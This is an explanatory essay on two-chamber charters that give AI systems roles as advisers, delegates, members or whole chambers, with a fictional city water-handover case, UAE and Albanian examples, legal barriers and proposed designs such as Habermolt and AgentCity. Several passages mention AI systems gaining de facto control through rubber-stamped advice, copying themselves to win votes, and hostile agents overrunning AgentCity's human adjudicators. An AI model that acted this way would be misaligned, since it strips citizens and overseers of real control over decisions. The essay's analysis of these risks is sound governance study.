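# Two-chamber charters for government with AI participation: who sits, how measures pass, and who can block irreversible harm

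## What is a two-chamber charter, and where could AI systems fit in it?

A charter is the founding document that sets a governing body's membership, powers and procedures, and the rules for changing them. National constitutions do this for states, and city charters for municipal governments. Most charters give a legislature the power to make law, and some divide it into two chambers, separately formed assemblies that each deliberate and vote on their own. Of 188 national parliaments, 81 have two chambers and 107 have one, according to *Human autonomy and oversight*, a guideline from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world association of parliaments.

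No known legislature has a chamber made up of AI systems. Anyone designing one therefore has to rely on indirect evidence from the record of human second chambers, the theory of legislatures, experiments with AI in group decisions, and proposals that mostly haven't been implemented.

### Why some legislatures have two chambers

*Bicameralism* (Bulmer 2017), a primer for constitution drafters, gives several reasons for a second chamber. One chamber can represent people by population while the other represents regions, professions or minorities. A second chamber also provides another forum for scrutiny, often a calmer one, and keeps a party that wins one majority from controlling all lawmaking. Some countries have a second chamber only because they inherited it, which is a weak reason to keep it, and Denmark and Sweden abolished theirs. Two chambers with opposing majorities and similar powers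 can deadlock, and voters may not know which to blame. If the majorities are the same, the second chamber may only duplicate the first.

James Madison defended the United States Senate by arguing that representatives may betray the people, and that this danger is greater when one body holds all legislative power than when "separate and dissimilar bodies" must agree. Ballotpedia's *Bicameralism* reproduces his argument. According to *Legislative Assemblies*, a set of course notes from Texas Tech University, any second chamber gives some protection against hasty law, but one of a different kind from the first probably gives more.

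An argument for AI seats could start from there, since AI systems differ from elected politicians in many ways. But difference alone proves little, because sixty people tossing coins would also differ from an elected assembly. A legislature can also get expert scrutiny without a second chamber. Sweden has a law council for technical review and the Netherlands has a council of state, as Bulmer points out, and neither is a house of parliament.

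### Approving, delaying and blocking

Vetoes vary greatly in strength. Under concurrent passage, a measure takes effect only if both chambers approve the same text. This gives each chamber an absolute veto, a refusal that no other body can override. If the chambers cannot agree, the bill lapses and existing law and policy stay in force. International IDEA's *Second Chambers in Federal Systems* lists Australia, Nigeria, Switzerland and the United States among the federations whose upper houses have an absolute veto over all bills, and warns that this power can produce gridlock.

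A suspensive veto only delays a measure or forces a second vote. In Ireland, if the Senate rejects a bill or fails to pass it within 90 days, the lower house has another 180 days to adopt it by simple majority. In Germany, for one class of bills, the lower house needs an absolute majority to override an objection that the upper house lodged by simple majority, and two-thirds to override one lodged by two-thirds.

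One chamber can have the power to delay some bills and veto others. Britain's unelected House of Lords could once veto any bill. The Institute for Government recounts that after the Lords blocked the 1909 budget, the Parliament Act 1911 replaced this veto with a power to delay. The UK Parliament puts the delay at up to two years under the 1911 Act and one year since 1949. But the 1911 Act left the Lords an absolute veto over bills to extend the lifetime of a Parliament, so a majority in the elected house cannot postpone its own election without the Lords' consent.

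A "survival veto" would work similarly. I use this term, which is not established in constitutional law, for a power to block a measure solely because it threatens irreversible and catastrophic harm. Harm is irreversible if later decisions cannot undo it, or if undoing it would be prohibitively difficult. The chamber might only be able to delay all other measures.

Someone has to decide which measures fall inside the reserved class. South Africa faces this problem with bills that affect its provinces, over which the upper house has stronger powers. The presiding officers of both houses classify each bill by consensus. If they can't agree, they ask a constitutional expert, then the two houses, and in the end either house can go to the Constitutional Court. A reserved class can also grow large. Germany's constitution treats bills that need the upper house's consent as exceptions, but according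 to International IDEA they make up more than half of the statutes that the federal parliament adopts.

Some chambers also use less power than the law gives them. The upper houses of Canada and the Netherlands can legally veto any law, but Bulmer observes that they rarely do, because the public sees them as lacking a democratic mandate. A chamber with AI members might be limited in the same way, or its AI members might lack the restraint that keeps human senators from using their powers.

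### Four roles for an AI system

An AI adviser drafts, analyses or recommends but has no vote. A chamber where only humans vote is a human-only body, even if AI advisers assist it. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) reports that all parliamentary uses of AI documented by December 2024 were assistive and tended to involve secondary tasks such as transcribing debates.

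Separating the drafting of laws from the vote on them is an old idea. John Stuart Mill wanted a small commission to write the laws on instructions from the representative assembly, which could veto the result. An AI adviser could take the commission's place without changing who votes. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which AI agents produced a range of legal proposals and a list of articles on which humans still had to arbitrate. The paper leaves open who decides what the agents debate, and whoever decides this could keep a proposal from being drafted and so from coming to a vote.

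An adviser can also have more influence than its title suggests. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems cannot stand for election, so they advise human politicians who all but promise to rubber-stamp the advice. The scenario shows that AI systems could make most of the decisions even if a charter gave them the weakest role on paper, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

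An AI delegate deliberates or votes on behalf of an identified person or group. *Habermolt* (2026) reports on a public platform where AI agents deliberate. Each agent starts from one person's views and takes part when that person cannot. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen such an agent, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* defends the idea, arguing that representatives exist because citizens cannot all be present.

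Political theorists have long distinguished delegates, who carry out their constituents' wishes, from trustees, who use their own judgment. South Africa's upper house has human delegates in the strict sense. On bills that affect the provinces, each provincial delegation has one vote and must cast it as its provincial legislature instructs.

Delegation to an AI system adds difficulties of its own. People may not tell their delegate the truth, and *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models users who reveal their preferences strategically, based on how the group will decide. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help citizens put their own case but should not speak for them, because communities need to verify that a message expresses their members' views and synthetic speech makes that harder.

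An AI member holds a seat and casts its own vote, which counts toward the result. No constituent instructs it on each measure, so it is closer to a trustee than a delegate. The nearest cases so far are symbolic. *Synthetic Politics* (Guglielmo, Staunæs and Malý) collects 56 AI-based political artefacts from 2000 to 2025, nearly four-fifths of them from 2022 or later. They include campaign avatars, government spokespersons and party figureheads, none of which has a vote in a legislature. Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) mentions chatbots that ran for office in Russia and New Zealand, but expresses doubt that a chatbot could do the rest of the job, such as negotiating with colleagues or taking responsibility for a decision.

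AI systems have the most power when they make up an entire chamber. Under concurrent passage, that chamber could block any measure even if no human voted against it.

### Whose interests a seat serves

A charter also has to settle whom an AI seat represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* starts from the idea that representation makes citizens' voices, opinions and perspectives present in policy-making. An AI seat can do this for human principals, the people on whose behalf the system acts. It could instead represent the AI system's own interests, which would need a quite different justification.

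*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) presents a thought experiment about Emma, an AI system with a mind much like an adult human's. Laws and economic rules govern her circumstances, but she has no vote or other say over them, which the paper treats as a possible wrongful disenfranchisement. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an account of personhood can provide the basis for a moral standing with direct political implications, so society need not first settle whether AI systems are sentient. The blog essay *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* adds that digital minds might be entitled to democratic representation, which current institutions could not provide.

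These arguments depend on what AI systems are or become. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses "digital minds" to mean the AI systems that are the main candidates for rights and welfare, and calls them "largely hypothetical" for now. It allows that current systems may matter morally, but only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. Asking the systems would not settle the question because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, developers could train them to deny that they are sentient, whether or not they are. Presumably developers could also train them to claim that they are sentient.

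Whether a seat belongs to an AI system or to the humans it represents affects how the charter handles removal and allocates votes. If an AI system serves the residents of a district badly, the obvious remedy is to replace it, but replacing a system that holds the seat in its own right looks more like expelling a citizen. Seats that represent humans can be allocated by population. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that one vote per AI instance would give most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

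### Four pairings of chambers

These roles can be combined across two chambers in many ways, but four combinations cover most cases. In the table, a mixed body is one in which humans vote alongside AI members or AI delegates.

| Pairing | Who votes | What AI votes can do under concurrent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Two human-only chambers with AI advisers | Humans in both chambers | Nothing directly; AI systems have influence only through advice |
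| One human-only chamber and one mixed | Humans in one; humans and AI systems in the other | Help to pass or stop a measure in the mixed chamber; the human-only chamber must still approve it |
| One human-only chamber and one all-AI | Humans in one; AI members in the other | Stop any measure, but pass none without the human-only chamber |
| Two mixed chambers | Humans and AI systems in both | Count towards both majorities; with enough seats, pass a measure against most of the human members |

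Of these design options, only the first resembles anything legislatures do today. Chambers fairly often mix different kinds of members, though all of them are human. Italy's president may appoint a few senators for life to sit beside the elected ones, and India's president appoints a few members of the upper house for their special knowledge.

### The city and its water system

In a fictional city, the charter pairs a human-only chamber with a mixed one. The Assembly has 100 human members, and the Review Chamber has 30 human members and 30 AI members. The AI seats exist to serve the city's residents.

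The city must decide whether to hand its water system to an AI operator for 20 years. Human staff run the system now. Over the 20 years they would retire or move to other work, and the city would train no successors. On paper the measure is temporary, because the city could take the system back when the term ends, but by then none of its people would know how to run it.

Whether that is irreversible harm depends on what it would take to rebuild the skills, and whether it is catastrophic depends on what happens if the AI operator fails or the city needs to remove it. Refusal also has a downside if the AI operator would have supplied cleaner or cheaper water in the meantime.

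If every member votes, a simple majority is 51 in the Assembly and 31 in the Review Chamber. The Review Chamber's 30 AI members cannot approve the handover by themselves, but they can block it if they all vote against it, because the 30 human votes fall one short of a majority. The 30 human members can also block the handover but not approve it alone.

Suppose the Assembly approves the handover and the Review Chamber refuses. Under concurrent passage, the human staff keep running the water system. Under a rule like Ireland's, the Assembly waits and then adopts the measure alone. India can resolve a deadlock with a joint sitting of both houses. If this city's 160 members sat jointly, the handover would need 81 votes, and the Assembly could supply all of them. If the Review Chamber's only absolute power is a survival veto, its refusal stands only if the loss of operating skill counts as irreversible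 and catastrophic, and the charter must specify who decides that.

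## What part do AI systems already play in government, and what does the law allow?

No government appears to have given an AI system a counted vote on a measure like the city's handover of its water system. Two governments have used titles that suggest a similar role. The United Arab Emirates announced an AI system as an "advisory member" of its Cabinet, and Albania has one with the title of minister. Some members of parliament now use AI to draft amendments. Whether a charter could go further depends on local law, especially on whether the obstacle is an ordinary statute or a constitution.

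### The UAE's Cabinet and its AI advisers

The UAE's Federal National Council debates bills but has no final power to block them, so the Cabinet has much of the lawmaking power that parliaments have elsewhere. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, it would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, where it would analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice. The system is called a member, but its role is advisory, and the announcement does not mention a vote.

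On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved a more elaborate system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Its 32 specialised AI assistants assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet and make recommendations from an approved set of sources, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the Advisor will connect new topics to past Cabinet decisions and present a final recommendation on each subject. It has no vote either. Ministers can presumably reject a recommendation, but it isn't clear whether they would have to give reasons.

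At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a potentially more powerful system, for issuing its decisions. WAM says the system operates "within a governed framework" with support from the Advisor and from agentic AI (AI that carries out a series of steps by itself). The stated aims are continuity of work and speed. The published wording doesn't settle whether the system can decide anything alone. AI systems could prepare decisions for ministers to approve between meetings, or some decisions could take effect without a minister approving each one. 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026) quotes an AI expert, Sami Abdelnour, who says that humans remain accountable for the final decision, but he is an outside commentator, so his statement doesn't establish what the framework allows.

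The Advisor also serves a second body, the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. WAM (2026) reported in April that this council reviews policies and legislation, then makes recommendations to the Cabinet. So two groups of humans review a bill in turn, but both get their analysis from the same AI system. If the system overlooks a drawback, both groups may overlook it too. The same could happen in two human-only chambers that shared an AI adviser, even though each would formally be free to disagree with the other.

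### Half of government work in two years

The UAE intends AI systems to make some administrative decisions by themselves. In April 2026 the government announced that it would move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*).

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, described the limits on AI in government services in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. The government reviewed its services and found that about 70% were suitable for some use of AI. It excluded the other 30% because the risk of a mistake was too high. It allows more autonomous decision-making for low-risk services, such as some document renewals. Al Olama called any decision that affects a person's livelihood "a red line".

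That line may be hard to draw. The first agents cover procurement, tax auditing, technical support and customer service. Losing a contract or receiving a large tax bill can make a small company fail. It would matter whether the agent only flags a tax return for an official or also determines what the company owes.

Al Olama said clearly that the institution that deployed an agent is responsible for any harm it causes a citizen. Every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, and both humans and AI systems audit it. According to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*, the minister or head of each federal body leads the team that introduces the technology there. An injured citizen therefore has someone to hold responsible, but might need access to the logs to show that the agent made a mistake.

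Much less is known about how well the agents perform. The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November 2026 sets targets of halving the time needed for government operations and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Without a baseline and a definition of accuracy, nobody outside the government could check whether it had met the second target, and neither target shows how often the agents make mistakes now.

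### Albania's Diella

Diella began in 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's portal for public services, where it helped people and businesses get official documents. The National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026).

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the AI system Diella as a member of his new cabinet. He said it would manage and award all public tenders, making them completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight or of how it would deal with attempts to manipulate Diella.

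Diella's legal standing is weaker than its title suggests. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, and only citizens are eligible. The presidential decree of September 2025 made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so legally it looks more like a project he answers for than a minister in his government.

Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice are used for Diella, has sued the Council of Ministers, Rama, the agency and a private company that worked on the project. She says she agreed to the use of her face and voice only on e-Albania. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports that her contract ended on 31 December 2025. A government spokeswoman called the suit absurd but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό*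 (2026) reports that by March 2026 an administrative court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had allowed the case to go ahead. Because the dispute is about Bisha's likeness, the court could rule without deciding whether an AI system can be a minister.

Rama argues that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins" where fair dealing is difficult. An AI system has no relatives who want a contract, but the people who build it, choose its data and write the tender specifications may. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation in September 2026 over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle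 money. This is a journalist's accusation, and neither it nor the investigation shows that Diella itself produced a corrupt decision.

It is unclear whether Diella has ever awarded a contract, so there is little basis for judging whether it has reduced corruption. Rama still defended it at the United Nations in September 2026, saying that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Making services more accessible is close to the original chatbot's purpose.

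### Drafting, sorting and summarising in parliaments

Parliaments have been slower than cabinets to take up AI. Bar-Siman-Tov reports that in a 2024 Inter-Parliamentary Union survey of 115 parliaments or chambers, 29% used AI for at least one function, up from 10% in 2020. The most common uses were transcription (20%), cybersecurity (15%) and translation (10%). Only 3% used AI to draft bills and manage amendments, but 27% planned to. The real figures are probably higher by now, and official surveys can miss members and staff who use a chatbot privately.

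Italy has gone further than most countries. In July 2025 its Chamber of Deputies presented three generative AI tools. One helps staff research legislation, another helps deputies write amendments in the correct form, and the third answers questions from the public about the Chamber's work. None has any formal power. The deputy who submits an amendment is responsible for it, and the Chamber votes on it as it would on any other.

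In Italy, the way an official or a program groups amendments can affect what members get to vote on, because when the house rejects one amendment, others with the same content can fall with it. In 2015 an Italian senator, Roberto Calderoli, used software to produce about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. No human staff could read that many, and the president of the Senate threw most of them out. Software that groups similar texts is an obvious response to this kind of obstruction, but a wrong grouping could remove a proposal without a vote unless a member notices and objects.

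In Chile, the Library of the National Congress uses software to identify people, bills and other items in records of debates and add machine-readable labels to them. The labels help the library assemble the history of each law. A mistake might mislead a reader about what a legislator said, but it would not change the law, and the library can correct it.

AI does less well at the central task of writing bills. Bar-Siman-Tov reported in 2025 that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, still drafted legislation less well than human experts. That comparison predates the strongest current models, so it is weak evidence about what they could do.

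### The European Parliament's experience

Staff at the European Parliament increasingly come across amendments written by AI, some of which cite laws that do not exist. According to TechCentral.ie, which drew on a Politico report, the Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, told members that one of them had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool and that legal experts had needed two days to show it was wrong. These are anecdotes from officials, and they don't include an error rate. Still, the second suggests that counting the time AI saves would miss the work it creates for others, since the member produced a bad legal argument with very little effort and the lawyers needed far longer to refute it.

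AI can also inflate the volume of parliamentary work. Anonymous sources cited in Update EU's *AI píše pozměňovací návrhy i otázky pro Evropskou komisi* say that some members use AI to appear more active, and that written questions to the European Commission are rising along with amendments. Some of these sources also say that the Commission uses AI to answer the questions. If so, both questions and answers may sometimes get little human attention, even though elected members use this procedure to hold the executive to account.

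Roberta Metsola, the European Parliament's president, told members that they remain responsible for every legislative decision, whatever tools they use. Chiocchetti accepts AI for organising large numbers of amendments but wants members themselves to draft and assess laws. The administration is preparing guidelines that will cover disclosure of AI use.

In November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution supporting the use of AI to evaluate and simplify EU law, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions. The resolution also states that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, The Brussels Times reports. The resolution is not binding, according to TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*.

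The resolution's scope largely depends on the word "purely". If a mixed chamber passes a measure with both human and AI votes, the decision is not purely automated. A refusal by an all-AI chamber would be, and that seems to be what the resolution opposes. The demand for human political responsibility may rule out more. Update EU summarises the members' position as keeping AI a support tool that takes no part in decisions, and on that reading a chamber could not have even one AI member.

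### What the law would have to allow

Legislatures can usually add an AI adviser with little legal change, since they can mostly choose whose advice they take. In the United States, however, several kinds of law are obstacles to making an AI a member, and some are harder to change than others.

Under Article I of the US Constitution, "No Person shall be a Representative" without being at least 25 and having been "seven Years a Citizen of the United States". No AI system is a citizen. Congress cannot relax these requirements by ordinary law because the Constitution fixes them, as the Supreme Court explained in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995). Changing them would take a constitutional amendment, which normally needs two-thirds of both houses and then three-quarters of the states. Congress controls naturalisation by statute, so it could in theory try to make an AI system a citizen, but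 the courts would then have to decide whether the system was a "person". In Britain, ordinary Acts of Parliament set the eligibility rules for the House of Commons, and a simple majority in each house could change them.

A legislature might instead keep its human members and give some of their power to an AI body. Article I also limits this, because it vests "All legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress. The courts let Congress leave details to an agency if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it, so an ordinary statute could probably allow an agency to use AI in writing regulations, with officials responsible for the result. Giving an AI chamber a veto over bills, even just a survival veto, would almost certainly take a constitutional amendment. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel certain executive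 decisions by itself, because Congress can make law only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. If Congress cannot give one of its own houses a new veto by statute, it can hardly give one to an AI chamber.

AI delegates who vote in place of elected members raise the question of whether a legislator's vote can be delegated. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US House of Representatives changed its rules so that absent members could vote through another member, who had to follow their exact instructions. A federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to the practice in 2021 without deciding whether it was constitutional. A chamber could try to admit AI delegates through a similar rule change, but the House precedent gives little support for this because every proxy was a member. France is stricter. Article 27 of its constitution makes a member's vote personal,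 voids binding instructions, and allows proxies only in exceptional cases, with no more than one per holder. Letting one AI system vote for a hundred absent deputies there would require a constitutional amendment.

Some US states have also passed laws against legal personhood for AI, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. Both are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature could repeal them. They matter most for an AI system that would hold a seat in its own right, as some moral arguments for AI representation would require. They might not stop a government from using an AI system as a tool to represent human residents.

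Repeal would not be enough to seat an AI member anyway. Corporations already are legal persons, and no corporation can sit in Congress.

If the fictional city were in Ohio, its 30 AI members could not hold office. The state constitution bars anyone from election or appointment to any office "unless possessed of the qualifications of an elector", and an elector must be an adult citizen of the United States. The city could not change this by amending its own charter. Ohio's voters would have to amend the state constitution, which takes a simple majority once the legislature or a citizens' petition has put the change on the ballot. Until then, the city could probably have 30 AI advisers in the Review Chamber, but the 30 human members would cast all the votes. Approving the handover of the water system would take 16 votes, and the AI systems could no longer block it.

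## What designs have been proposed for AI delegates, AI members and AI chambers?

The Ohio version of the city would have 30 AI advisers and no AI votes, so it would resemble the most cautious of the published designs, the "synthetic chamber". In other designs, AI systems could vote on behalf of absent citizens, pass rules for an economy of AI agents, or hold authority over people during an emergency or even permanently. Most of these designs exist only on paper. The exception is Habermolt, a public website whose developers have published data on how people use it.

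### The synthetic chamber

In *Synthetic Chamber*, Staunæs and Malý propose a constitutional body in which several AI agents produce competing opinions that a legislature could answer in public. The agents would run on large language models, and outsiders could audit their opinions. The agents would not have to agree, because the proposal aims to give disagreement a permanent place in lawmaking. Some would speak for interests that have no voters, such as the long-term future or the non-human world.

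The proposal builds on two older ideas. The philosopher Bruno Latour imagined a "Parliament of Things", where spokespeople would represent rivers, forests and other non-human things in politics. Christopher Stone, a law professor, argued in 1972 that a guardian should be able to go to court for a forest, much as a guardian does for a child.

Suppose a member of the city's Assembly proposes the handover of the water system. One agent might argue for households that want lower bills now. Another might argue for residents 20 years from now, who would inherit a city with no trained operators. The Assembly's members would respond to both and then vote. Staunæs describes the chamber as a model for "multi-agent parliamentary mediation", which suggests that humans would still make the decision. If so, the agents could not pass or stop the handover, though a member who publicly dismissed a strong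 objection might lose votes at the next election.

The agents' influence depends largely on whether the legislature has to answer their opinions. If members can ignore the opinions, the agents differ from ordinary AI advisers only in title. If the charter requires an answer to each opinion before a vote, the agents could delay a bill by writing a great many of them. The charter would then need to cap the number of opinions to prevent the kind of obstruction that Calderoli attempted with software in Italy.

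Weinberg (2026) argues more generally, in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. An assembly without technical staff could not tell whether the agent representing future residents was built to favour the company bidding for the water contract. Staunæs and Malý's answer is auditability, which helps only if someone competent does the audits.

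The experience behind the proposal comes largely from art. Staunæs co-founded Denmark's Synthetic Party, which has a chatbot as its figurehead, and has exhibited AI parties and virtual politicians from several countries together. These projects are evidence that people can stage a debate between political chatbots, but not that a legislature would make better decisions after hearing one.

### Habermolt's delegates

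Habermolt gives each user an AI delegate. The agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a text file. On a schedule the user sets, it checks the open deliberations, joins those where it judges it knows the user's views well enough, and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. It can read the other agents' opinions and, if it thinks an important position is missing, propose a statement for the whole group to adopt. Every agent then ranks all the proposed statements.

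The platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every rival by a majority wins. But majorities can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then counts indirect victories through chains of pairwise wins, and rates each chain by its weakest win. A statement wins if its strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

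The platform has no rounds and no final vote. When an agent adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents next act. Until then, the count includes preferences that no agent has expressed. This is tolerable on a discussion site, but a legislature could hardly count votes this way.

Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has contributed, and the platform then recalculates the result. Nobody can veto the winning statement, but it is not binding.

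*Habermolt* reports data from 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. That is a poor sign for a design that relies on people to catch their delegate's mistakes. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by Low and Duys, who built the platform, suggests that people don't bother to check when the outcome doesn't affect their lives. Users might indeed check more carefully if the deliberation set their water bills. But an agent that takes part in more deliberations gives its user more to check, and correcting its memory doesn't correct what it has already said in them.

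The agents also seem to express the habits of the underlying model as well as their users' views. The researchers measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the closest match. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting the user averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without consultation began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and people who complete an interview may differ from those who don't. Longer user profiles did not make opinions more distinctive, so collecting more data about each person may not solve the problem.

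The winning statements also tended to be vague. The researchers had two AI models judge the platform's method against nine alternatives. The platform's statements did best at representing the agents' opinions, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practicality. A single AI system instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but fewer agents would recognise its text as their own. A law must specify who has to do what, and by when, so if delegates can agree only on a bland statement, whoever turns it into a bill will make many of the real decisions.

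### When does a delegate represent someone faithfully?

*Habermolt* describes a formal test from a 2025 paper by Jarrett and colleagues. A delegate represents a person faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person taking part. This can be written as F(d, r) = F(h, r), where F is the rule that turns everyone's contributions into a decision, d is what the delegate contributes, h is what the human would have contributed, and r is what everyone else contributes. The delegate doesn't have to use the person's words or arguments. Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to act as representatives in consensus-finding and found that current models could come close to this standard.

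In a large vote, however, the test is very easy to pass. Suppose 100 residents send delegates to vote on the water handover, and 60 of them would have voted against it in person. If any one delegate votes the wrong way, the handover still fails, so each delegate passes the test on its own. But if the delegates of 15 opponents make the same mistake, the handover passes by 55 votes to 45. A charter that used this test would have to apply it to the delegates as a group as well as one at a time. It would also have to estimate how absent people would have voted, perhaps by asking a random sample to vote in person and comparing the results.

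### Proxies with a vote

AI Frontiers describes AI proxies that would help people vote on ballot measures and, much more speculatively, vote for them. In the most radical version, each citizen's proxy sits in a legislature where millions of proxies debate and vote on bills. If a citizen's past votes and conversations make their position clear, the proxy can vote without consulting them. If it is unsure, it asks them questions, and it could ask them to vote directly on the issues they care about most. Ballots could then have hundreds of items, with more options than yes and no.

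If such a legislature replaced the city's Assembly, the proxy of a resident who had always voted for lower bills might support the water handover without asking her, even though she may never have thought about what losing its operators would mean for the city. A proxy that learns from past votes is most likely to go wrong on new kinds of questions, and decisions with irreversible consequences will often involve such questions. AI Frontiers accepts that predictions may not carry over from one type of question to another, and suggests that the proxy check its guesses and consult its user as often as the user wants. The user would still have to predict which questions will matter.

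Proxies could also speak for children, animals and future generations, according to AI Frontiers. These proxies would lack the main safeguard the others have. An animal or an unborn person cannot correct a proxy that misunderstands them, so whoever wrote the proxy's instructions would effectively hold the seat.

The most serious objection is that people might lose the ability to govern themselves. People form political preferences by arguing with others, so an AI system can't simply find those preferences ready-made. AI Frontiers raises this objection and largely concedes it. It says people are "probably not okay" with AI passing all the laws while they forget how to do democracy, and that they might allow AI only to help them deliberate, which would turn the proxy back into an adviser.

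Low and Duys discuss a similar objection to delegates, as well as the objection that predicting what someone would prefer does not give a delegate a mandate to act for them. They agree that delegates could not act responsibly without new technical and social infrastructure. They respond that delegates are meant for decisions from which people are absent today because including them costs too much, and should not replace anyone who already takes part. This defence is reasonable for a tenants' association that hardly anyone attends, but much weaker for a legislature, where elected members already take part.

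### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives AI agents the power to legislate, but only over an economy of AI agents, not a state. The agents belong to different owners and earn money by doing tasks. Together they decide how to split a large task into smaller ones, each with a budget, a deadline and a quality standard. They pass these decisions as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically as written, and humans adjudicate.

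A measure starts when an agent proposes a way to divide a task and finds enough sponsors, normally five. An AI clerk publishes data on past performance. The agents take a straw poll, debate in random order for up to three rounds, and then rank the options. Each agent has one vote, regardless of wealth or reputation, and 60% must take part. The option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes. Software then checks it against a constitution written by humans, and another clerk uses a template to turn it into a contract. After a final check that the contract matches what the agents approved, agents bid for the work.

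No human votes on the measure, but every agent has a human owner who loses money if it misbehaves. An Override Panel, with a quorum of at least five people, can freeze operations, order sanctions and amend the constitution. The agents can't change the constitution, the legislative procedure or the formula for their own reputations. An earlier working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), also has adjudicators step in before any irreversible action.

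In AgentCity, the agents' votes are enough to pass a measure unless the software rejects it or the panel steps in. AI votes therefore have more power in one respect than they would in an all-AI chamber under concurrent passage, where the other chamber must also approve the measure.

The software check covers only four things: the budget, whether capable agents are available, the separation of the branches, and whether the dependencies between tasks are consistent. Ruan and Zhang claim that it makes unconstitutional legislation "impossible, not merely punishable". If the city used such a system to schedule repairs, the agents could vote to put off work on a failing dam, and the plan might pass all four checks, so somebody on the panel would have to notice the problem.

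Ruan and Zhang raise the strongest objection to their own design. If most agents turn hostile and someone has also corrupted the human adjudicators, the design has no defence left. They say that at least one branch must stay honest, and that selecting legislators and adjudicators separately is the only protection. They also assume that the AI clerks are trustworthy, although clerks run the debate and write the contracts, and they leave the problem of a corrupt clerk to future work. Their reply to worries about vote-rigging is more modest than the claim about impossible legislation, because they aim to make the losses from manipulation exceed the gains and don't promise to prevent it.

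When the April 2026 version of the paper was written, only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts had been run. The main experiments were still in progress and were planned to run 200 simulated agents for 200 rounds, with 15% of them adversarial from the start and more joining halfway through. The experiments also replace the human adjudicators with fixed decision rules, so even excellent results would reveal little about how a panel of busy people would perform. Both authors work for the NetX Foundation, and Ruan's earlier framework runs on a NETX token, so the foundation could profit if the idea caught on.

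### A crisis power for 72 hours

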